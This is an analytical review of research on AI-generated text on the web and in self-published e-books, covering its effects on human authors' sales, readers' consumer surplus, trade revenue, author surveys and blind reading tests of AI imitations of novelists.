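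Nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text came from poorly connected sites, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. By August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% of pages in the best connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and WordPress.org.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found a much lower overall share, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same free version of Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors and left out pages with very little text, which may explain part of the gap. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew's figure was 35%. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reported the same share for new websites by mid-2025.

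### Counting new books

The most thorough estimate for books comes from a working paper by Reimers and Waldfogel, revised in May 2026. They searched Amazon for new English-language e-books in each of its 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and found about ten million. They randomly sampled up to 160 books from each category and month, for a total of 331,360, and weighted the results to match the true size of each category. They ran Pangram on a 1,000-word preview of 48,193 of these books. To follow authors' careers, they also collected all 479,650 e-books published between 2008 and 2025 in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, women sleuths and US travel.

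The share of new books with AI text in the preview was close to zero in 2022 and reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025, as monthly releases tripled to more than 300,000. This table shows the full-year averages, which are lower, alongside Bowker's counts of self-published titles with ISBNs, from Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
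|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published titles with an ISBN | 2.46 million | 2.64 million | 2.55 million | 3.53 million |
| New English-language e-books on Amazon | 1.29 million | 1.76 million | 1.84 million | 3.08 million |
| Share of those e-books with AI text | about 0% | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| E-books without AI text | 1.29 million | 1.35 million | 1.22 million | 1.45 million |

The bottom row, derived from the two above it, shows that people published at least as many e-books without detectable AI text in 2025 as in 2022. AI books have therefore added to the number of human ones rather than replacing them.

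A simple check supports the detector's results. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, its share of new e-books in 2025 would be

(3.08 − 1.29) ÷ 3.08 = 58%

which is close to the 53% that Pangram found. The first figure doesn't depend on a detector at all.

A preview covers only the start of a book, so a book will count as human if its author wrote the first chapter and a model wrote the rest. A human novel with a machine-written preface may count as AI. Pangram labelled about 95% of the previews as either wholly human or wholly AI, so mixed openings were rare. The research organisation Epoch AI tested a June 2026 version of Pangram on passages of about 500 words. Pangram flagged none of the 165 passages of human fiction and missed one of the 99 in which a model imitated a particular fiction writer. It missed a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing, so the true AI share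 could be higher for some kinds of non-fiction.

The two counts of new titles conflict for 2023 and 2024, when Amazon's releases grew by 43% but the number of ISBNs barely changed. Reimers and Waldfogel report a different ISBN series, which falls from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, and they concluded that the influx was largely confined to Amazon. Their series ends before 2025, when a jump in ISBNs showed that the growth had reached them too.

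Neither count gives the number of distinct works. Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US* points out that many e-books have no ISBN. But a novel sold as a hardback, a paperback and an e-book needs three. A Bowker manager attributed the 2025 jump partly to easier publication in several formats and to new tools that help people write, distribute and market books. Between 2022 and 2025, traditional publishers' output rose 10%, compared with 43.5% for self-publishing.

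### Novels and travel guides

Reimers and Waldfogel compared each Amazon category's busiest month in 2025 with its busiest month in 2022 and found that most of the fastest-growing categories were non-fiction.

| Amazon category | Busiest month of 2025 as a multiple of 2022's |
|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1 |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9 |
| Self-help | 5.3 |
| Computers and technology | 4.5 |
| Teen and young adult | 3.4 |
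| Romance | 3.1 |
| Mystery, thriller and suspense | 2.9 |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 2.5 |
| Literature and fiction | 1.3 |
| Education and teaching | 0.9 |

"Literature and fiction" had the third-smallest growth of the 30 categories, so the influx may include few literary novels. Popular genres, which include much of what people read for pleasure, grew far more. Romance rose threefold and travel guides ninefold, but romance is one of Amazon's seven largest categories and travel isn't, so the two may have added about the same number of books.

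Fiction made up roughly 21% of the 3.53 million self-published titles Bowker counted in 2025, with 477,104 adult fiction titles and 265,615 children's fiction titles. Traditional publishers brought out 39,681 adult fiction titles that year, slightly fewer than the year before and about one-twelfth the number self-published.

On Amazon, a smaller share of fiction than of non-fiction is machine-written. From 2023 to 2025, romance had the fourth-lowest AI share of the site's 30 categories and literature and fiction the fifth-lowest, while travel had the highest. Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure of 20% for self-published genre novels fits this pattern, although they counted only books with substantial AI text.

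Romance releases tripled even though comparatively little AI text was detected in them. Much of the growth may have come late in 2025, which would have had little effect on a three-year average. Human romance writers may also have published more, or used models mainly for later chapters that the previews don't include.

### How many people read the AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most of these books, so they counted each book's Amazon ratings instead. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and human books 81.9. The comparison is biased against AI books because many of the human ones came out between 2020 and 2022, so readers had more time to rate them.

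To correct for this, the economists counted every book's ratings in February 2026 and again in April. From the increase, they calculated how quickly books of each age gain ratings and projected how many each book would have six years after its release. On this measure, AI books from 2023 to 2025 typically get 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. Their ratings are also lower, averaging 4.22 stars compared with 4.46 for human books.

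Ratings are an imperfect measure of sales and a worse measure of reading, since a rating doesn't show whether anyone finished the book. Some ratings may also be fake. In an older set of Amazon e-books, the correlation between ratings and sales (both on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. That is good enough to compare large groups of books but not individual titles. AI books also rank below human ones in Amazon's sales ranks, which don't depend on anyone leaving a rating.

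The six-year projection may overstate how well AI books do. No AI book in the sample was more than about three years old, so the later part of the projection relies on books from before ChatGPT. If readers forget AI books sooner than those earlier books, the real gap is wider.

Much of the gap reflects who uses AI. In the eight narrow categories, more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors with earlier books. Among the established authors, the least successful were the most likely to use it. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author to separate these differences between authors from the effect of AI itself.

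| How many fewer ratings AI books get | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with all human books | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Compared with the same author's human books | 35% | 30% | 29% |

The bottom row shows that the same author's books attract about a third fewer ratings when they contain AI text, so weak authors can't be the only reason AI books do badly. AI may not explain the whole gap, since authors may use a model for quick side projects and write the books they care about themselves.

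Reimers and Waldfogel think the decline in the bottom row reflects better models, but their evidence is weak. The drop from 35% to 29% is well within the margin of error. When they also accounted for how many AI books each author had already published, the figures were 35%, 31% and 33%, which is almost no improvement. The change in the top row is clearer, and much of it probably comes from more capable authors taking up AI.

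The 200 most-used releases in each category and month did not detectably improve. Together they come to as many as 6,000 books a month, far more than anyone could read. The gains were large among lower-ranked books. In a category where releases doubled, a book ranked below about 600th for its month would be expected to get more than twice as much use as a book at that rank would have otherwise. Readers who stick to the most popular new books will hardly notice this, but it could help a fan of mysteries set in bakeries who has already read all the popular ones.

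### Authors who were already publishing

To see whether AI books were driving out established authors, Reimers and Waldfogel grouped authors in the eight narrow categories by the month of their first book, from 2010 to 2022. They compared each group's output with what authors usually publish that many years into their careers. Output was steady from 2020 to mid-2023 and rose above its earlier level from 2024. By contrast, studies of stock images and anime-style art had found that human artists produced less after AI images arrived.

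The extra books seem to be ones that authors wrote with AI. A later revision of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), reports that established authors' output of books without AI text has been stable, so they have not replaced their own writing with a model's, at least in total.

The totals could hide many authors quitting. If a third of authors gave up and the rest published 50% more books, output would be unchanged. The method also can't detect people who would have published a first novel in 2025 but decided not to try, and Akerlof's argument implies that unknown authors should suffer first. Authors' earnings can also fall while output holds steady. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports that AI books are reducing human authors' earnings.

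### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books had added to consumer surplus. They inferred each book's appeal from its popularity, then calculated the total value of the books released that year with and without the AI books.

They began by treating each book's projected ratings as its sales. They assumed that Americans could buy up to ten new books each in a year, and divided the book's sales by that total to get its market share, *s*. The share of possible purchases that nobody made is *s*₀. The appeal of a book, δ, is then

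δ = ln(*s*) − ln(*s*₀) − σ ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*₀))

and the surplus from all the books on offer is proportional to

ln(1 + (Σe^(δ ÷ (1 − σ)))^(1 − σ))

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one new book can replace another. If σ is close to 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other new books and adds little value. If it is close to 0, most of the book's readers would otherwise have done something other than read a new book. The economists used 0.443, from an earlier study of theirs, and also tried 0.25 and 0.75.

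The formulas look forbidding, but they simplify. As long as people buy only a small part of those ten books, the gain from AI books is approximately

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *a*))^(1 − σ) − 1

where *a* is the AI books' share of all use of that year's releases. The paper doesn't give *a*, but its results for 2025 imply a value of about 12% whichever σ one starts from. With σ at 0.443, for instance, (1 ÷ 0.88)^0.557 − 1 comes to a little over 7%.

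| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of new e-books | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| AI share of their use (implied) | about 1% | about 6% | about 12% |
| Gain in consumer surplus | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Gain if σ is 0.75 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Gain if σ is 0.25 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |

The second row matters most for the future of reading. AI books made up more than half of the e-books released in 2025 but accounted for only about an eighth of the use, close to the 12.1% of copies sold that Chakrabarty and colleagues found for genre novels. Their share of all book reading must be lower, because people also read printed books and books from earlier years, but it doubled between 2024 and 2025.

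The calculation can't show whether AI books lead people to read more. In this model, σ is roughly the fraction of AI books' readership that comes at the expense of other new books. By choosing 0.443, the economists assumed that a little under half of the time spent reading AI books would otherwise have gone to human-written new releases, and the rest to something else, such as television or older novels. They took this value from research they published in 2021, before anyone was selling novels written by ChatGPT.

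Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates of the gain have varied between versions of their paper. In January 2026 they expected AI eventually to raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, puts the gain at about 5% so far and 10% at the late-2025 rate of publication. The summary's figures compare all books from before and after ChatGPT, so they include changes unrelated to AI. The estimated gain comes entirely from the increase in the number of books. If the average book had become worse without that increase, surplus would have fallen by 13%.

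As with the simpler formula, the most serious omission is the time people spend finding a book. Conversable Economist, whose author reads many middling mysteries, accepts that more of them would be a modest benefit if readers can easily ignore the bad books. Suppose a year's new books are worth $200 to someone beyond what they pay. A 7.2% gain is then worth $14.40. If that person values an hour at $15, one extra hour a year spent sorting through bad books would cancel the gain.

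## What happened to the sales of human-written books

A machine-written novel can please its readers and still reduce other novelists' sales. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of consumer surplus covers only the effect on readers. In July 2026, Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for lost sales among self-published genre novels on Amazon. Readers of these novels often want more of the same kind of story.

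### 14,419 novels and their daily sales

One of the five largest American publishers gave the researchers daily sales records for about 500,000 Amazon listings, which account for roughly 95% of e-book copies sold. The researchers started with all genre novels self-published between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped any that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking, because such books hardly sell, and drew 15,000 of the rest at random, keeping the mix of genres and release dates. They had usable sales data for 14,419 of these, up to the end of June 2026. About 60% were romances of some kind. None included a disclosure of whether AI had helped write it.

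Reimers and Waldfogel tested only previews, but Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained the whole text of each novel from its author, a library or Amazon, and ran Pangram on every chapter. A book's score is the percentage of its segments that Pangram did not label as human. The researchers called a score of zero "no AI text", up to 25% "light" and anything higher "substantial".

A single flagged segment is enough to move a novel out of the first group, so the "light" group probably includes some books that people wrote unaided. Pangram's makers report a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied to each segment, and a novel had 250 segments, the chance of at least one false flag would be

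1 − 0.9996²⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

| | No AI text | Light AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of novels | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of copies sold around launch | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue around launch | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the top 5% by early sales | 73% | 17% | 10% |

These figures imply that the average novel with substantial AI text sold about 47% fewer copies than the average novel with none. Novels with more than half their text flagged as AI-generated did even worse, making up 15% of titles but only 7.9% of copies sold.

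Some AI novels still sold very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies in its first year. The researchers checked how much of each novel's wording already existed in a few other books. They looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the words in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the top 200 with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. This overlap doesn't show that a novel copied any particular book. By this measure, human-written bestsellers are much closer to AI bestsellers than to the prize novels, so bestselling human authors probably face more direct competition from AI than literary novelists do.

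The 12.1% in the table is an average over more than three years of releases, but the quarterly share of sales going to novels with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, these novels also made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25 in their genres.

The sample contains only books from 2023 or later, so the 20% is a share of sales of recent novels. If older novels account for half of what readers buy, the AI share of the whole market would be about 10%. Chakrabarty and colleagues made the top 25 by ranking only the novels in their sample, so it differs from Amazon's own chart. If they sampled one eligible novel in twenty, their top 25 would correspond roughly to Amazon's top 500.

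### Why the growth figures mislead

According to the paper, the number of novels grew faster than the revenue from them between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The total number of novels released grew 38.3-fold and the number that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by 54%.

Most of the rise in the total number of novels and the fall in revenue per book would have happened without AI. The count begins at zero in January 2023, so even if authors had released the same number of novels every quarter, the total after 13 quarters would have been 13 times the total after one. Revenue per book would also have fallen, because every novel in the sample was new at the start and most were more than a year old by the end.

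Suppose authors release 100 novels each quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every quarter after that. Revenue is $100,000 in the first quarter. In the thirteenth it is

100 × $1,000 + 1,200 × $200 = $340,000

and the average has dropped from $1,000 a book to about $262, although no author is worse off than before.

| Change from quarter 1 to quarter 13 | Imaginary market | Novels in the study |
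|---|---|---|
| Novels released per quarter | no change | about tripled |
| Novels released so far | 13-fold | 38.3-fold |
| Novels selling in the quarter | 13-fold | 19.2-fold |
| Revenue in the quarter | 3.4-fold | 8.9-fold |
| Revenue per selling novel | down 74% | down 54% |

Revenue per book falls more steeply in the imaginary market, which has no AI, than in the real one. The imaginary market's numbers are invented, and a slower drop in sales after launch would give a smaller fall. But the example shows that the 19.2-fold and 8.9-fold figures aren't enough to tell whether AI books took money from anyone. The first row is better evidence of an influx. For the total to grow 38.3-fold, later quarters must have averaged (38.3 − 1) ÷ 12, or about 3.1 times as many releases as the first.

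The same starting point affects the top 25. The sample includes only about 376 novels from the first quarter of 2023, spread over eight genres. Science fiction makes up 3.1% of the sample, so it probably had about a dozen novels that quarter, all of which would have been in its "top 25". Human-written novels were bound to lose places as the list became harder to get onto.

### The first 90 days

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the novels of 2023 with those of 2025 more fairly, by counting only each book's pre-orders and sales in its first 90 days. Every book gets the same time on sale, so the age of the catalogue doesn't affect the result.

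Average revenue per selling book still fell in six of eight genres. Adding thousands of poorly selling AI novels would lower the average even if no human author lost a sale, so the researchers repeated the comparison for novels with no AI text and found that revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres. This is the best evidence so far that self-publishing novelists who don't use AI are doing worse.

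The evidence that AI caused the fall in launch revenue is weaker. Average launch revenue rose in 2024 in all three groups of novels and dropped below its 2023 level only in 2025. AI text was already spreading quickly in 2024, so if it were the main influence, revenue should have fallen that year too. Demand for fiction in general followed a similar path. Publishers Weekly reports that American sales of printed adult fiction grew by nearly 5% in 2024 and by only 1% in 2025.

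Human authors also compete with one another. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's figures, the number of new e-books without AI text rose by about 7% between 2023 and 2025. If spending on these books had stayed the same, the increase alone would have reduced revenue per book by about 7%.

The group of novels with no AI text may also have changed. If nine novelists earn $1,000 a book and a tenth earns $10,000, the average is $1,900. If the tenth starts using a model to rewrite an occasional paragraph, that author's books move into the "light" group, and the average for the group with no AI text falls to $1,000, although nobody has lost any income. This is probably not the main explanation, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors were less likely than others to use AI.

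Finally, the revenue figures are approximate. The researchers multiplied copies by price, but their records don't separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited. If readers have shifted between buying and borrowing, authors' income may have changed by more or less than the estimated revenue.

The AI novels' sales give a rough limit on how much they could have taken from other novels. They earned 11.3% of launch revenue. If readers would otherwise have spent all of that on the other novels in the sample, those novels would have earned 11.3 ÷ 88.7, or about 13%, more. In mid-2026, when AI novels reached 20% of copies sold, the same calculation gives 25% more copies for the other novels. Reimers and Waldfogel assumed that a little under half of AI books' readers came from other new books, which would reduce these figures to roughly 6% and 11%. Human authors could lose more than the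 full 13% or 25% only if AI novels also forced down prices or drove readers away altogether.

### Kindle Unlimited and the fantasy exception

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for signs that human-written novels did worse where AI was more common. In the genres and months with the fewest AI novels, books with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places, compared with about 63% where AI novels were most common. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since each top-25 place an AI novel takes is one that another novel can't have. Places still matter to authors because many readers choose from the top of a list.

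The researchers next compared the genres with the most novels available on Kindle Unlimited to those with the fewest, leaving out the genres in the middle. Over the whole sample, novels with no AI text had a lead of about 60 percentage points in their share of copies sold. After adjusting for how common AI novels were, the researchers found that this lead was 8.5 points smaller in the genres that rely most on Kindle Unlimited than in those that rely on it least.

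Subscribers have less reason to be careful about what they choose. Someone who pays $5 for a novel by an unknown author may read the reviews first, but a subscriber can try one at no extra charge and give up after ten pages. The way Amazon pays authors could also hurt human writers. Suppose its fund holds $10 million and subscribers read 2 billion pages, so authors earn half a cent a page. If subscribers then read another 250 million pages of AI novels on top of their usual reading, the rate falls to 0.44 cents. Unless Amazon adds money to the fund, human authors lose 11% of their income from it, even though subscribers read their books as much as before.

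The Kindle Unlimited result is only suggestive, because the comparison covers eight genres and so has only a few on each side. Readers of sports romance also differ from readers of general fiction in many ways besides how they pay. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the difference does not show that Kindle Unlimited had an effect.

The paper's main argument against a general slump is that weaker demand for all self-published fiction should also have hurt fantasy, supernatural and horror novels. Instead, this was the only group in which revenue per book rose for novels with no AI text, by 35%. AI text also reached this group last and was least common there.

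But even if AI made no difference, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the genre with the least AI did best. Fantasy also benefited from "romantasy", a mixture of romance and fantasy that Sparber describes as a billion-dollar business. Science fiction is an awkward case for the argument. It was one of the three genres in which AI novels gained top-25 places fastest, yet its revenue per book rose by 4% across all novels and fell only for those with no AI text.

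AI novels have probably taken some sales from human-written novels, since they now sell in large numbers to readers of the same genres, but how much of the fall they caused is unknown. A stronger test would track the same writers' earnings over several years. It would also compare genres that AI reached early with similar genres that it reached late, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with television.

Whether AI-generated books reduce sales of human-written ones matters in court as well as to authors. Judge Chhabria thought this kind of market dilution could decide whether training on copyrighted books is fair use, but he had no good evidence of it when he ruled in the case against Meta.

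### Do the two big studies conflict?

Reimers and Waldfogel's results look more encouraging. Established authors published more after 2023, and average use of human-written books, measured by ratings, stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025.

Output can hold steady even as revenue falls. A novelist who published two books a year and earned $5,000 from each made $10,000 a year. If each book now earns $4,000, the novelist has to publish five books every two years to make the same income. Falling income can lead authors to publish more, at least until they give up. Many others write for pleasure or started their current novel before sales weakened, so their output would barely change.

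The steady use of human-written books is harder to reconcile with a fall in revenue per book. The difference may arise partly because Reimers and Waldfogel cover all 30 of Amazon's categories, from cookbooks to law, so losses in romance and thrillers might not show in the total. They may also have counted some books as human-written that contain AI text beyond the preview.

The two teams also calculate averages differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide total revenue by the number of books, so a few bestsellers have a large influence. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of each book's ratings, which reflects the typical book better. If the most successful of the ten novelists in the earlier example sees her earnings fall from $10,000 to $5,000 while the other nine still earn $1,000 each, the ordinary average falls by 26%, from $1,900 to $1,400, but the average based on logarithms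 falls by only 7%. If AI novels mainly hurt the better-selling self-published authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues would find a clear fall, while Reimers and Waldfogel would find almost none.

Both studies can therefore be right. Neither directly measures authors' annual take-home income, which matters most for whether they can afford to keep writing.

### The wider book trade

Self-published e-books account for a minority of spending on books, and the rest of the trade is doing well. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* puts 2025 American revenue from trade books, those sold to the general public, at $21.7 billion. *With Three Quarters in the Books, U.S. Publishing Revenue Up 6.4%* (Albanese, 2026) gives figures from more than 1,400 publishers for 2026 up to September. Publishers Weekly (2026) counts printed copies sold in the first quarter.

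British publishers' revenue, including exports, reached a record £7.4 billion in 2025, according to Print Business' *Publishing figures prove books retain their appeal*. NielsenIQ's *The UK Book Consumer 2025* covers how many print and digital books people bought. Alex Call, charts editor of the trade magazine The Bookseller, reports print sales for the first 14 weeks of 2026.

| Change on the year before | 2025 | 2026 so far |
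|---|---|---|
| US trade revenue | +2.7% | +7.0% (January–September) |
| US adult fiction revenue | +3.9% | +12.7% (January–September) |
| US trade e-book revenue | +3.0% | −3.3% (January–September) |
| US printed copies sold | +0.3% | −3.1% (January–March) |
| UK fiction revenue | +8% | n/a |
| UK books bought, all formats | −2% (January–November) | n/a |
| UK printed copies sold | n/a | −0.4% (first 14 weeks) |

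In both countries, revenue has grown faster than the number of books sold, partly because prices have risen. Call's figures show that the value of British print sales rose by 1.8% while the number of copies sold fell slightly, even though an earlier Easter should have helped the 2026 figures. According to The Bookseller's *A record year looms as print sales pass £1bn*, British print sales reached a billion pounds earlier in 2026 than in any previous year. Because prices have risen, this may not be a record for the number of books sold. Total American publishing revenue grew by 16.1% between 2021 and 2025, slightly less than consumer prices did.

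American print sales peaked at 839.7 million copies in 2021 and fell about 9% to 762.4 million in 2025. But Publishers Weekly reports an estimate from Circana, which collects the sales data, that adult fiction sold nearly 50% more copies in 2025 than in 2020. Human novelists have therefore kept most of the gains they made during the pandemic and the years after it, when TikTok recommendations created many bestsellers.

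A few titles account for much of the recent growth. American sales of printed romance rose by 3.9% in 2025, or about 1.65 million copies. A special edition of *Onyx Storm*, a romantasy novel by Rebecca Yarros, sold nearly 1.7 million copies. The standard edition sold only a third as many, which suggests that many buyers wanted an attractive physical book as well as the story. Despite the romantasy boom, sales of printed fantasy fell by 8.7% from 2024.

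Sparber reports that Barnes & Noble and independent bookshops are opening new branches and selling more, and publishers' revenue from physical shops rose by 7.2% in 2025, more than twice as fast as their revenue from online retailers. Publishers count a sale when a shop orders the book, so stocking new branches may have raised revenue before any reader bought a copy. That could explain part of the gap between the strong revenue figures for 2026 and the weak start in copies sold.

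None of this shows that people are reading more, since the share of Americans who read on an average day was the same in 2025 as in 2024. People can give books away, collect them or leave them unread. But publishers' fiction revenue should not be growing by 12.7% if readers could no longer find human-written novels or no longer wanted them. Akerlof's argument also implies that sales should be healthy here, because bookshops and established publishers vouch for what they sell.

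E-books are the weak spot, and most machine-written books are e-books. Publishers' e-book revenue fell by 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, as it would if AI books were driving readers away. But a shift to audiobooks would explain the drop at least as well, because audiobook revenue rose by 12.9% over the same period. E-book revenue had also grown in 2025, even though more than half of Amazon's new e-books already contained AI text.

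Printed self-help books sold 26.3% fewer copies in early 2026 than a year before. Sales would probably have dropped with or without AI, because the year before had an exceptional hit whose popularity would fade, Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory*, which sold 2.8 million copies in 2025. The drop may look like an effect of AI because machine-written self-help books have multiplied on Amazon and chatbots give free advice.

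### What authors say about income and AI

Sales figures don't show writers' incomes, so researchers have asked writers directly. Collett's survey for the University of Cambridge ran from February to May 2025 and included 258 novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing. Most of the novelists had a publisher, and only 10% self-published.

Of the novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. These are the writers' own judgements, and a novelist whose sales have dropped can't easily tell whether AI was the cause. Novelists who feel threatened by AI may also have been more likely to respond. Even if Collett had picked the 258 respondents at random, the 39% figure would have a margin of error of about six points.

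Much of the reported damage comes from uses of AI other than writing novels. Collett says that most authors can't live on their novels and depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, which is "rapidly drying up" because of AI. That income paid for their time to write. AI could therefore reduce the number of human-written novels even if nobody bought a machine-written one, and neither of the Amazon studies would identify the cause of the decline. Some novelists also blamed AI for fake reviews that gave their books low ratings and mixed up the characters' names.

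Of everyone surveyed, 66% said romance writers were "extremely threatened", compared with 61% for thriller writers and 60% for crime writers. The Amazon results partly support this view about romance, since romance releases have tripled and launch revenue per human-written novel fell in all four romance groups. But in bookshops, romance was among the genres that grew.

Some respondents expected a two-tier market, with human-written novels as a luxury and AI fiction cheap or free. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of genre novels, the shares of copies sold and revenue imply that AI novels so far cost only about 8% less than those with no AI text. The gap is wider across all of Amazon's categories, where AI books cost $7.93 on average and human ones $16.53, but the human books there include expensive textbooks and legal guides.

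Authors disagree about using AI themselves, and the surveys aren't directly comparable.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collett, February–May 2025 | 258 published British novelists | 33% |
| BookBub, April 2025 | 1,229 authors, mostly self-published | 45% |
| A survey from November 2025 | Writers of all kinds | 61% |
| The same survey | Fiction authors only | 42% |

Reimers and Waldfogel cite the last two surveys. The higher figure for writers of all kinds suggests that novelists are more reluctant than, say, people who write for companies.

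Most novelists who use AI don't seem to let it write their books. In Collett's survey, about 20% used it to look up information and around 8% to edit their own text, while 97% felt "extremely negative" about AI writing a whole novel. These answers are consistent with Amazon's catalogue, where a detector found AI text in only about a tenth of established authors' recent books. Novelists may have understated their use of AI, but the survey was anonymous, and the detector's results don't depend on their honesty.

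More than three-quarters of the authors in BookBub's survey who didn't use AI considered it unethical. Financial pressure may eventually test that view. A novel with substantial AI text sells about half as many copies as one without, but an author who can produce it in a tenth of the time would still earn more per hour.

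## Blind reading tests and the effect of an AI label

The weaker sales of AI novels don't prove that readers dislike the writing, because buyers also respond to covers, advertising and authors they already know. In a blind test, readers see only the text and don't know who or what wrote it, so these other influences can't affect their choices.

### Imitations of 50 authors

The most thorough blind test appears in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. They asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three of the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a passage the author had published. Each writer earned $75 for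 writing their own version of the passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit. The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions.

Two groups of readers then compared the human and AI versions in pairs. One was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other was 516 college-educated readers from Britain and the United States, recruited online. To judge quality, readers picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation.

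The researchers repeated the test with fine-tuned models for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into prose. They left the test passages out of the training data.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage in 75 of 100 pairs, the odds of choosing it are 75 ÷ 25, or 3, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 25 ÷ 75, or ⅓. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything below 1 favours the human passages. Calculated this way, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes a preference look stronger than it is. The share of choices that went to AI is

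share = √(odds ratio) ÷ (1 + √(odds ratio))

which matches the percentages that the paper reports for the fine-tuned models.

| | Odds ratio, prompting alone | AI chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

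When the AI text came from prompting alone, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, though they still chose AI more than a quarter of the time. General readers slightly preferred the AI passages on quality (57%) but hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

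Trained readers also came to favor the AI passages after fine-tuning, partly because it removed habits typical of chatbot prose. Before fine-tuning, these readers tended to reject the passages that Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored as most machine-like, and clichés explained about a sixth of this pattern. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

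Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text, which the researchers did not try to turn into a novel.

The fine-tuned result is based on only 30 machine-written passages, one per author. The human passages were also imitations, by people who would normally write in their own voices. A fine-tuned model may well imitate Han Kang better than a talented graduate student does, but the study didn't test whether it writes better than she does.

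Vara also asked her friends to tell her own writing from passages that a model trained on her work had produced for her unfinished novel. One friend expected Mahajan to do best because he teaches at Brown University and has known Vara for years, but according to Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, Mahajan couldn't tell her work from the model's. Vara had made the test hard by including passages of hers that she thought could pass for AI. She prides herself on doing something new in each book, and it hurt to find that a model could imitate a book it hadn't been trained on.

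### Readers who want different things

General readers had favoured machine-written text in earlier tests too. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers were more likely to think a person had written a poem if it was by GPT-3.5 than if it was by a famous poet. They also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so general readers liked machine-written poetry well before AI could write a decent novel.

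In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred AI. The number of readers makes random error tiny, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages. Claude chose the human passages and wrote the competing ones. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) argues that some of Claude's choices weren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short passages help AI because they don't need to stay coherent for long.

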